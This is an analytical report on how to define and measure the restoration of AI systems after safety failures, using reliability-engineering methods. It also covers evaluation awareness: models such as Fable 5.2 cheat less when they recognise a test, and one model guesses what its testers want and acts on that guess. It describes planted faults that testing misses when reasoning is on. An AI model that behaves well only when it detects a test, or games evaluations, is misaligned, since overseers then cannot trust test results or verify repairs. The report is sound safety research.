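| The harm has stopped | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
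| An earlier version is running | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The incident's own tests pass | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Behaviour matches the reference version | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| The cause is gone and a 14-day trial has passed | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

For the same company and the same incidents, M(24 hours) can be 0.90 or zero depending on the definition of "restored", so readers can't interpret the number unless the company states its definition. The zeros in the last row occur because no system can complete a 14-day trial in less than 14 days. The company could instead backdate the restoration to the day of the repair once the trial ends. That would be reasonable in a yearly report, but it wouldn't help a manager decide tonight whether to switch the system back on.

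A system can also meet a later one of the five definitions without meeting an earlier one, although the figures happen to fall from row to row. For example, a newly repaired system can pass every test without any earlier version running, and harm can continue while an earlier version is running.

### How closely a system can be compared with its reference

Tests can show that a repaired system matches its reference version only to within the smallest difference they can detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adapted the checks that laboratories apply to their scales. The test questions covered whether a model would take more resources than its task needed, accept being stopped, and help with harmful requests.

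Each version answered every question twice. Two sets of answers from an unchanged model should differ only by chance, so comparing them measures the noise. This null test would have helped the 2025 auditors of GPT-5 judge whether the model had changed or their test was unstable. Kaplan then trained two small public models on medical advice, a known share of which was harmful, to find out how much bad training the questions could detect. When the questions detected nothing, Kaplan calculated how large a change could still be hidden.

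With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the method could usually detect a change of about 3 percentage points in how often Qwen3.5-9B turned down extra resources. For the other model, the change had to be 8 to 11 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A fault that appears in one answer in 10,000 is a change of 0.01 points, far too small for this comparison to detect.

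Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, and an operator can turn this reasoning off. With reasoning on, Kaplan could not distinguish a version trained on 75% harmful advice from one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the version trained on harmful advice turned down extra resources 30 points less often, and the share of its medical answers that were harmful rose from 2% to 42%. An operator who tested only the default setting could have declared this model restored, and the fault would have reappeared when somebody turned reasoning off to save money. Relying on a single average over all the questions would also be risky, because in an earlier trial that average did not change even though two kinds of behaviour had clearly worsened. These were small models with a deliberate fault, so the size of the effect may differ in commercial models.

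Whether a model counts as restored also depends on which version it is compared with. The original Qwen refused 87% of harmful requests, while the version trained on correct medical advice refused 79%, though with only 35 requests that gap could be chance. A repaired model that refused 80% would match the version trained on medical advice but might fall short of the original.

### Whether an earlier version is a reliable baseline

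*R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on AI that recovers from failures, relies heavily on earlier versions. It defines a safety margin as a set of criteria for counting a system as safe. If one version meets the criteria and every update preserves them, all later versions meet them too, by induction. If a version fails the criteria anyway, developers stop it and use trusted earlier versions to diagnose the fault and build a new safe checkpoint. According to the paper, these past versions passed validation under earlier conditions, so "they provide a reliable baseline for isolating novel threats and restoring safety".

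The argument is persuasive for diagnosis, because engineers can give the old and new versions the same inputs and look for differences. This narrows the search for the cause even if the old version has faults of its own.

Past validation is weak evidence that a system has been restored, because it shows only that a version passed certain tests under the conditions at the time. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe advice on 10% of questions about a weight-loss drug. In March, one question in a million is about the drug, so the chatbot fails once in 10 million questions. By September the drug is popular, and one question in 10,000 is about it. With the same weights, the chatbot now fails once in 100,000 questions, 100 times as often.

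Attackers also learn new methods, so a version that resisted every known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) in March may have no defence against one published in June. The version's own prompt and tools may also have changed since it was tested. If testers approved an agent when it could only read a database, their approval is little help once it can delete one.

The old version may also have had the fault. If nobody tested for it, as with sycophancy in GPT-4o, the old version's validation is no evidence either way.

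Sun and colleagues partly allow for this, since they want developers to redefine the safety margin after a serious failure and verify the new checkpoint against it. The proposal is sensible with that step, but the assurance then comes from the new tests rather than the version's history. Still, an earlier version has an advantage over a new repair because people have already used it a great deal.

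### How many clean trials a repair needs

If a system fails in a share p of uses, the probability that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough clean trials that a system failing at exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, n is 29,956, so testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim. Engineers call testing that allows no failures zero-failure testing. According to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), it is typically used in mechanical and electrical engineering, where each run can be very expensive.

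For a chatbot, most of the work is in judging the answers. People who can check 100 answers an hour would need 300 hours to check 30,000. An automatic judge is much faster, but its mistakes can far outnumber the real failures. Kaplan's judge agreed with reviewers on 96% of the clearest answers. At that rate it would misjudge about 1,200 of the 30,000 answers, while a system at the limit would produce only three real failures. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases largely cancel out when it rates a model before and after a change. That helps when comparing a system with a reference version, but not when measuring an absolute failure rate.

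The trials also have to be independent. Putting 300 questions to a system 100 times each does not give 30,000 independent trials, because a fault may depend on a question that is not among the 300. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) examined very rare failures in language models and found that many were concentrated at a few specific values in the questions. A test set that omitted those values would make the models look more reliable than they are.

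Finally, the trials have to represent real use. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes software that turns plain English into formal engineering models and eventually succeeded in all 604 cases. The paper concludes with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.5%, but only for the mixture of prompts and AI models it tested.

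An operator could test the repaired system more realistically by replaying past conversations through it. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a research digest, reports that this measures misbehaviour more accurately. Privacy rules may limit this method, as they limited Anthropic's engineers in 2025, and it cannot test how the system responds to questions users have not yet asked.

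One way to reduce the number of trials is to make the failure more likely during the test. The programming textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) recommends this for elusive bugs. If engineers know a type of question that raises the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about 300 trials of that type without a failure will show that the rate for those questions has fallen. Tests based on the incident itself need few trials for the same reason.

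Testers can also estimate the rate of a rare failure from more common events. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if failures are much rarer than one in n, n ordinary samples will almost always contain none, whatever the exact rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that breaks the failure into stages. Suppose testers score how close each answer comes to being dangerous. If one answer in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on up to a fourth level that counts as failure, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and testers can estimate each stage from a few hundred trials. The method needs a score that rises gradually as the system approaches failure, and a backdoor may cause a failure without any such rise.

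An earlier version has the advantage that ordinary use has already tested it. Suppose people used it 30 million times and nobody reported the failure. If users would report 1% of such failures, that record is equivalent to 300,000 clean trials, ten times the requirement, but if they would report none, it provides no evidence. A long record without reports is therefore good evidence that a version doesn't produce garbled text, which users tend to report, but poor evidence that it doesn't flatter them, which they seldom report.

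A limit of 1 failure in 10,000 may still be too lax. A chatbot that answers 10 million questions a day could meet that limit and still fail almost 1,000 times a day.

### Faulty systems that pass

A faulty system would probably fail at least once in a large number of trials. The probability that a system which passes them all is sound also depends on how often repairs work. These two probabilities are easy to confuse. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* considers a bug that appears in 10% of runs and concludes that after 44 clean runs there is a 99% probability that the fix was a real improvement. Strictly, 99% is the probability that 44 runs would have exposed the bug if it were still there.

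Suppose a company's repairs succeed 80% of the time, and its tests catch 70% of the failed ones and never reject a sound system. Out of 100 repairs, 80 work and pass. Of the 20 that fail, the tests catch 14 and miss 6. So 86 systems pass, and 6 of them, or about 7%, are still faulty. If r is the share of repairs that succeed and d is the share of failed repairs that the tests catch, then

share of passing systems still faulty = (1 − r)(1 − d) / [r + (1 − r)(1 − d)]

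| Repairs that succeed | Failed repairs the tests catch | Passing systems still faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 7% |
| 80% | 95% | 1% |
| 50% | 70% | 23% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% |

The same tests are therefore much less reassuring when the engineers don't understand the fault, because fewer of their repairs will work.

If engineers try again whenever the tests catch a failed repair, and each attempt has the same odds, every system eventually passes, but 7% are still faulty. M(t) calculated from the company's records would approach 1, while the true value could not exceed 0.93.

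Nobody knows these percentages for real AI repairs. A company could estimate how many failed repairs its tests catch by planting known faults in copies of its system, which is roughly what Kaplan did with harmful advice. The share caught depends heavily on the fault and the settings. Kaplan's questions would nearly always have caught the 75% version with reasoning off, but rarely with reasoning on. Faults that a company invents may also be easier to find than ones it doesn't know about.

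A second test that independently caught 70% of the remaining faults would reduce the 7% to about 2%, but one that missed mostly the same faults as the first would leave it close to 7%.

### Models that recognise a test

Both calculations assume that a system behaves in a test as it does in real use. Many language models can recognise a test, and some then behave differently. Researchers call the problem evaluation awareness.

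By 2025 there was good evidence that models could tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues found that leading models did so better than chance, as *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) recounts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two other experiments from 2025. In one, inserting or removing passages about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In the other, adjusting models' internal awareness of tests changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models.

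A November 2026 example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which took a shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it into cheating, according to *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). When the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share fell to 7%. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative because it took only a couple of days and the result comes from one task. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, so its excellent scores on tasks built to catch cheating are weak evidence of general honesty.

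Anthropic's own audit of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, supports the same conclusion. In 43% of audit transcripts, signs inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these figures from Anthropic's safety report and objects that the company did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

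*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites two studies with more reassuring results. In one, only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% when they believed they were in a test. In the other, models' stated suspicions had little effect on what they did. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, has mixed evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. But in one run, a model guessed that it was in a simulated test where the correct answer might be to refuse, decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

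*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) may explain some of the disagreement. It measured awareness in six ways and found that the results were barely related, so a model that often recognises tests does not necessarily behave differently in them. It seems best to treat evaluation awareness as a serious problem for some models and tests, and to measure it in each case.

When models act on this awareness, both calculations give worse results. A model might fail only a fifth as often when it recognises a test, which is about the reduction in Fable 5.2's cheating. Then 30,000 clean trials that the model recognised would show only that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 2,000 real uses. If awareness also halved the share of failed repairs that the tests catch, from 70% to 35%, then 14% of passing systems would be faulty instead of 7%. A model that behaved perfectly whenever it recognised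 a test could pass any number of such trials.

Repairs may even make the problem worse. The digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that training models on descriptions of how evaluations are designed causes them to score as safer on benchmarks. If a company publishes its tests after an incident for the sake of openness, those tests may end up in its next model's training data.

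Testers can reduce the difference between tests and real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety evaluations and during real traffic, and finds similar rates except in jailbreak tests. This check is useful, but it counts only suspicions that the model writes down. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took tasks from the real programming work of the UK's AI Security Institute, which let it separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial setting. If the task itself causes the suspicion, the model will be just as suspicious in real use, so the test is still representative.

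### What interpretability can add

Interpretability research studies a model's internal activity, so it can provide evidence that does not depend on the model's answers. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* uses the GPT-4o incident to make this case, arguing that external testing had given OpenAI little insight into what its training was changing inside the model. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the argument, but its point about GPT-4o is fair.

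For someone checking a repair, the best evidence comes from Kaplan's experiment. With reasoning on, the model's answers hardly changed until 90% of its training advice was harmful, but its internal signs of bad traits grew steadily with the share of harmful advice. An engineer who compared those signs before and after a repair could have detected a fault that did not show in the answers.

Engineers can now also get written descriptions of a model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit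 of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this, which a count of written suspicions would miss.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, but now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. That work includes finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. One reason is that models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning may become a less reliable guide. Anthropic already uses interpretability tools for monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

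The main limit is that interpretability is better at finding a fault than at ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but thinks "failure to do so tells us little". If the tools still find the fault after a repair, the engineers should start again. If the tools find nothing, the fault may be gone, or it may be in a form they cannot detect.

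The tools can also find things that are not there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several common methods can produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. An engineer should therefore check that a method finds nothing in a random network, and little difference between two copies of the same model, before trusting what it finds in a repaired model.

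Even an imperfect internal check is useful because it misses different faults than ordinary tests do. If it caught half of the faulty systems that passed those tests in the example above, the share still faulty would fall from 7% to just under 4%.

Internal methods can also improve ordinary tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simply adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complicated methods. Testers who suppress a model's awareness of the test may see behaviour closer to normal, although the adjustment could change other behaviour too. An outside company that can only send questions to a model cannot use these methods.

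### Whether the definition is empty without a known good state

If no state of an AI system is known to be sound, there may seem to be nothing to restore the system to and no way to apply the telecom definition.

The definition requires restoring the system to a specified condition, which need not be fully understood. The ITU, for example, set an acceptable rate of cut-off calls without requiring proof that a telephone network was free of faults. An AI operator can likewise specify a bounded set of behaviours, with a limit for each and a way to test it. The safety margin that Sun and colleagues propose is one such set.

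The operator of the health-advice assistant that began to recommend unsafe doses could count it as restored once tests show, with 95% confidence, that it gives unsafe doses in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers. The tests would use questions drawn from last month's real traffic, with reasoning on and off. The assistant would also have to answer a minimum share of ordinary health questions usefully. The operator could then record how often its staff met these conditions within a week of a failure, and use that share to estimate the probability of restoring the assistant within a week.

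The operator can claim only that the assistant is restored with respect to doses, for the sort of questions people asked last month. It cannot conclude that the assistant handles suicidal users well, or that it will still give safe doses after an update to its prompt. Customers who see the word "restored" may well assume both, so the operator should publish the condition along with the probability.

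It is also hard to decide when to write the condition. If the operator writes it before any failure, it may leave out the behaviour that goes wrong, as OpenAI's tests left out sycophancy, but an operator that waits until afterwards can choose tests that the repaired system will pass. A reasonable compromise is to choose a core set of tests in advance, have an outside evaluator add tests for the particular incident, and keep some of the tests secret from the engineers doing the repair. The added tests would make each incident's condition slightly different, so the operator should report results on the core set separately if it wants to compare repairs from year to year.

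## Estimating the probability of restoration from few incidents

Once an operator has defined "restored", it can estimate the probability of restoration by counting how often its staff restore the system within the time limit. A telephone company can base that count on thousands of similar repairs, but an AI company may have only a handful of comparable safety failures, some of them still unrepaired.

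### What the record has to contain

Estimating the probability of restoration requires comparable failures, the same rules for deciding when each one starts and ends, and data that include unfinished repairs.

GitLab, which runs a platform for storing and building software, aims to mitigate more than 80% of serious incidents within 30 minutes of the first impact on customers, according to *Incident Metrics*, a page in its staff handbook. In maintainability notation, the target is M(30 minutes) > 0.8 for containment.

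GitLab's counting rules can also make its results look better than they are. If nobody recorded when the impact began, GitLab measures from when staff declared the incident, which usually makes the incident look shorter. GitLab also counts only incidents that have a resolution time. Suppose staff contain eight of ten incidents within 30 minutes and a ninth in 45, while the tenth has been open for three hours. GitLab's rule gives eight out of nine, or 89%, which meets the target. But the open incident has already missed the limit, so the true figure is eight out of ten, or 80%, which falls just short.

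This probably matters little to GitLab, because staff usually resolve an open incident soon, and it then enters the count. An AI company that copied the rule could leave a fault out of its count for months. Waymo's freeway fault was still unrepaired at the end of November 2026, so it would not be counted.

### How to count unfinished repairs

A repair that is unfinished after six days is evidence that some repairs take longer than six days. Statisticians call its time censored because its final length is unknown. They usually include censored times by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, published in 1958, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends.

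Each time someone finishes a repair, the analyst calculates what share of the repairs open at that moment stayed open. Multiplying these shares up to time t gives the probability that a repair is still unfinished at t, and M(t) is one minus that probability.

In a hypothetical record of eight failures, engineers repaired five after 1, 2, 4, 9 and 20 days. The other three repairs were still unfinished after 3, 6 and 25 days, when the record ended.

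| Day on which a repair finished | Repairs open just before | Share that stayed open | Probability of still being unfinished | M(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The repair with three days on record counts as open on days 1 and 2 and then drops out, because nobody knows what happened to it afterwards.

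The estimate of M(10 days) is 0.60. Dropping the unfinished repairs would give four out of five, or 0.80. Counting them all as missing the ten-day limit would give four out of eight, or 0.50, although two of them could still meet it. The 0.60 estimate is better than either of these but still very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.

The method works only if the unfinished repairs are otherwise like the rest. That assumption is reasonable when repairs are unfinished only because the records end, but not when a company gives up on its hardest repairs. GM abandoned Cruise's robotaxi service 435 days after the collision in San Francisco. Treating that as a censored time would imply that Cruise might still have returned on day 500, so the analyst should record the service as never restored.

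### Why three Claude faults cannot give a general figure

Anthropic ended the three Claude Code faults of spring 2026 after 34, 15 and 4 days. Two of the three repairs took less than 30 days, so the simplest estimate of M(30 days), the probability of restoration within 30 days, is 0.67. With only three incidents, the exact 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

Fitting a lognormal distribution doesn't help, because three values are far too few to estimate how much repair times vary. The fitted median is 12.7 days and the fitted 95th percentile is 75 days, but even if the median were exactly right, the true 95th percentile could plausibly be anywhere from 32 days to more than 2,000 years.

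The three repairs were also of different kinds. Engineers reversed a deliberate setting, corrected a bug in the code and removed a line from the prompt. The repairs were not independent either, because Anthropic found the harmful prompt line during an investigation that it had begun in early March, six weeks before it added the line. That repair took only four days, probably partly because engineers were already looking for faults. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's prompt and uses a more gradual release for any change that might make Claude less capable, so the old intervals reflect procedures that it has since changed.

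A few incidents can more easily contradict a claim than support it. Suppose Anthropic had promised a 90% chance of repairing such faults within seven days. It would have missed that limit in two of three attempts. If the promise were true and the repairs independent, the chance of two or more misses would be only 2.8%.

### Faults that nobody can repair everywhere

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. If it is found to have a dangerous fault, the developer can release corrected weights but cannot make anyone install them. Some people with copies will never hear about the correction, and anyone exploiting the fault has a reason to keep the old version. People may also have trained new models from the original, and these can carry the same fault.

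Whether the failure is repairable depends on what counts as the item. Engineers might restore the developer's own service in a day, but they may never finish restoring every copy in use. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and owners replace 600 within 30 days, another 250 later and 150 never. If the item is a single copy, M(30 days) is 0.6, and M(t) never rises above 0.85. A real developer may not know how many copies exist.

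A simple formula covers failures that are never repaired:

M(t) = πF(t)

π is the share of failures that someone can repair, which ITU called repair coverage. F(t) is the distribution of repair times for those failures alone. If π is 0.9 and F(30 days) is 0.8, M(30 days) is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

As with telephone faults that nobody can remove, M(t) then never passes 0.9, and the true mean repair time is infinite. A company that averages only its finished repairs could lower its MTTR by abandoning the hardest ones, but under M(t) each abandoned repair counts as a failure to restore the system within the time limit.

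Medical statisticians use the same formula in cure models. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) traces the standard version to papers by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952. In medicine the event is usually a relapse or a death, so never reaching it is a good outcome, whereas in maintenance the event is the repair, so never reaching it is a bad one.

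Estimating π requires long follow-up. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that when follow-up is short, nobody can distinguish the cases that will never reach the event from those that haven't reached it yet. Their example is a leukaemia trial that followed patients for about seven years. The last relapse or death came more than a year before the end, so the survival curve had levelled off. When they cut the same data off after one year, the curve was still falling, and they couldn't tell from it where it would level off.

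Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a check for whether follow-up is long enough. In maintenance terms, it divides the share of repairable faults still open at the end of follow-up by the share of all faults still open then. The ratio should be below 0.05. If 90% of faults are repairable (π = 0.9) and repair times are lognormal with a σ of 1, follow-up has to last about 13 times the median repair time. For a median of two weeks, that is six months. If σ is 1.5 instead, follow-up has to last nearly two years, by which time the company may have replaced the product.

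Estimating the probability of restoration within a time limit avoids most of this difficulty. Under a 30-day limit, a repair that takes 31 days and one that never happens both count as misses. Once every incident in the record is at least 30 days old, the analyst can estimate M(30 days) as the proportion of incidents restored within 30 days, without knowing π.

### How recurrence changes the count

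Some repairs get a system working again without removing the fault. *Imperfect repair* (Brown and Proschan, 1983) models repeated repairs to a device. Each repair makes the device as good as new with probability p, and otherwise leaves it only as good as it was just before it failed. The model treats repairs as taking almost no time, so it describes how failures recur but cannot be used to estimate how long repairs take.

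*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) reviews later models in which a repair reduces a device's "virtual age". This matters only if the failure rate changes with age. Software doesn't wear out, so for an AI system it makes more sense to let p be the probability that a repair removes the cause of the failure. Rolling back to a version that already had the fault and retraining that only hides it are both incomplete repairs in this sense.

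If each repair has probability p of removing the cause of a fault, and every incomplete repair leads to a recurrence, engineers need 1/p repairs per fault on average. Suppose a company has ten faults, finishes each repair within a day, and removes the cause half the time. Its record will contain about 20 incidents, all apparently restored within a day, so its estimate of M(1 day) will be 1. If the company counts each fault once, and counts it as restored only if the first repair lasts, the estimate will be about 0.5.

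With perfect repairs, the same company would have recorded only ten successes. Bad repairs therefore add successes to a company's record when it logs each recurrence as a new failure. To prevent this, the company should link each recurrence to the original incident and count the original restoration as a miss if the same cause returns within a stated period. Waymo's June 2026 software update would then count as a miss instead of a 42-day repair, if the autumn lane entries had the same cause.

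### What drills can prove

A company can plant faults in a copy of its system and time the repairs, rather than wait for dozens of real safety failures. Equipment buyers have done this for decades. *MIL-STD-471A* (1975), a US military standard, includes tests with simulated faults, a procedure for choosing which repairs to sample, and tests for percentiles of repair time.

The formula for clean trials, n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), also applies to drills. Here p is the largest share of misses a company will accept, and n is the number of drills it must complete without missing the time limit to be 95% confident that its true share of misses is no higher than p.

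| Probability of restoration within the limit, at 95% confidence | Drills needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| At least 0.90 | 29 |
| At least 0.95 | 59 |
| At least 0.99 | 299 |

At one drill a week, 29 drills take just under seven months. The 299 drills would take nearly six years, during which the system and its staff would change many times. The drills must also be independent, a condition Quality Digest stresses when it explains the formula. Repeating one drill 29 times measures only how well the staff handle that drill.

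Good operators will often fail a test that allows no misses. *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing Attribute and Variables Demonstration Test Planning* (2023) calculates that a component with a true reliability of 99% has only a 75% chance of passing the 29-trial test for 90% reliability. A plan with 46 trials and one permitted failure raises that chance to 92%. An operator that restores 95% of failures in time would fail the 29-drill test about three times in four.

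The operator has to choose its plan in advance and publish every miss. Otherwise it could start again after each miss and would eventually get 29 clean drills in a row, even if its true rate were poor. *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a British guide to reliability and maintainability, also says that both sides must agree on the requirements before a demonstration. Operators could also train staff for the specific faults used in the drills. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* warns of a similar problem with software that developers have adjusted to pass a test.

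Real faults are usually harder to repair than rehearsed ones. Whoever plants a fault already knows what it is and when it began, as in the retraining experiments. Few people designing a drill would think to include a coincidence like the two unrelated changes that hid Claude Code's deletion bug from Anthropic's engineers.

The estimate also depends on the mix of faults used in drills. Suppose a company's staff restore 95% of prompt faults within the limit but only 40% of faults that the model learned in training. If every drill uses a prompt fault, the estimated probability will be about 0.95. If real failures are split evenly between the two kinds, the true probability is 0.675. Telephone engineers can choose drills in proportion to known failure rates, but AI companies don't have such rates.

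A separate team could make drills more realistic by reusing faults from past incidents, planting them without warning the people on duty, and timing the restoration from when each fault is planted. The results would probably still be too optimistic, and an operator may learn more from the weak steps the drills reveal than from the estimated probability of restoration.

### Whether the criticism of MTTR also applies to M(t)

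Many people who run large software services distrust MTTR. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report published by Google, Davidovič used simulations to argue that MTTR is a poor basis for decisions or for judging trends. According to Blameless' *What are MTTx metrics good for*, Davidovič simulated an improvement that always shortened repairs at three companies, yet MTTR appeared to get worse in 38%, 40% and 20% of the simulations, respectively.

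*Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, by Courtney Nash, reports a similar result. Nash founded the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of more than 10,000 public reports of software incidents from about 600 organisations. In a simulation, Nash shortened the incidents by 10% and compared their average durations, which often showed no improvement or one much larger than 10%. The comparison was fairly reliable only for a company with thousands of incidents. Verica, the company behind the database, recommends abandoning MTTR.

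One cause is the small number of very long incidents. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), a blog post, argues that if these account for most of the downtime, the average of a sample may be far from the true mean. Brooker (2026) adds that customers are more likely to run into a long outage than a short one. For repair time T, a customer who arrives at a random moment during an outage waits on average

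E[T²] / (2 × E[T])

where E denotes the mean. For the erratic and steady repair crews that had the same MTTR of 3.3 hours, this wait is 4.5 hours and 1.8 hours respectively.

M(t) is much less sensitive to extreme values, because a very long repair counts as only one miss. But under a 24-hour limit, a 25-hour repair and a 25-week repair both count as one miss, so an operator should also publish its longest repairs.

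Other criticisms of MTTR also apply to M(t). Nash points out that people often disagree about when an incident started or stopped. A disagreement of a few hours hardly changes an average, but it can turn a success into a miss if the repair finished near the limit. M(t) is also a poor way to detect improvement. If the erratic crew, whose median repair takes two hours, shortened every repair by 10%, M(4 hours) would rise from 0.76 to 0.79. An analyst would need about 2,700 incidents before that change and 2,700 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

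Nash objects more broadly that MTTR comes from factories, where the same machines break in the same ways, whereas software incidents differ too much to average. Nora Jones, who ran the incident-analysis company Jeli, likewise argues in Dark Reading's *Why Mean Time to Repair No Longer Serves* that incidents vary widely within one organisation. Limiting M(t) to one class of failure partly answers this objection but leaves even fewer incidents to count.

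Nash would rather organisations study incidents individually, including near misses, and look at how many people and teams each one involved. For an AI company with three or four serious failures a year, that seems better than calculating a percentage from them. M(t) is more useful as a requirement that the company can test with drills.

### The nearest current work on AI systems

In *Tutorial*, an overview of safe and reliable machine learning, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) described model maintenance as largely an open problem. They asked how developers could tell that a model needed an update and how to update it safely.

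Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, come closer to a maintainability measure. They adapt established engineering methods to AI and list recoverability as one of six dimensions of reliability. Recoverability covers whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure, and they propose measuring it by mean time to detect, MTTR and the success of rollbacks. These measures cover most of what goes into a maintainability figure, but the paper doesn't combine them into a probability of restoration within a time limit. Its use of MTTR is also open to the criticisms that Davidovič and Nash made.

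Pan and colleagues' treatment of updates is more useful here. They count retraining, policy changes and tighter permission limits as repairs. Each change that a self-modifying system keeps is also a repair, with its own version number. Engineers then test the new version independently and compare failure rates before and after the change.

That comparison would help to estimate p, the probability that a repair removes the cause, but it requires records of both use and failures. If a fault caused ten failures per million tasks, engineers would need about 300,000 tasks without a failure after the repair to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Pan and colleagues note that no public collection of AI failures has this information, and that engineers cannot calculate failure rates from incident reports alone. In their view, experiments with planted faults can't substitute for this information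 until field data confirm the results.

Even a larger record can be misleading, as Pan and colleagues found when they examined 224 occasions on which Waymo's test cars left autonomous mode in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied more than a simple random process would produce, and once the researchers allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero. AI incidents that cluster in the same way would provide less information than the same number of independent incidents.

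Pan and colleagues also argue that evidence may expire when the model, its data sources or its tools change. A company that runs one drill a week and updates its system every month would go through about seven versions before it completed 29 drills. It would therefore have to decide which updates were minor enough for the earlier drills to count, and repeat the drills that the other updates affected.

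### A target that an operator could test

Military specifications are a good model for the wording. *MIL-N-85005A(AS)*, a specification for aircraft equipment, sets the 95th percentile of repair time at half an hour. It excludes the time to reach the equipment inside the aircraft and assumes that technicians can find the fault with built-in tests and standard support equipment. A buyer therefore knows what counts as repair time and which resources the supplier has assumed.

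The time needed to test an AI system limits how strict the target can be. Showing that the health-advice assistant recommends unsafe doses in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers takes about 300 hours of human judging, so 29 drills would take 8,700 hours, or about a year's work for five people. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would take only 30 hours per drill, and would be reasonable if the test used questions that are especially likely to cause a bad answer.

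With illustrative numbers, the operator's target might read:

> This target covers failures in which the assistant recommends unsafe doses after a change to its weights, system prompt or safeguards. The on-call team, following the written procedure, will have at least a 0.90 probability of restoring the assistant within seven days of the faulty version going live. "Restored" means that tests show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to difficult dose questions are unsafe, and that the assistant still answers at least 95% of a fixed set of ordinary health questions usefully. A restoration counts as a miss if the same cause produces another failure within 30 days. We support the probability at 95% confidence with 29 varied, unannounced drills on the current system, none of which was a miss. A drill counts as a miss if the planted fault is still present at the end. We will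 publish the results of all drills and real failures, including unfinished repairs.
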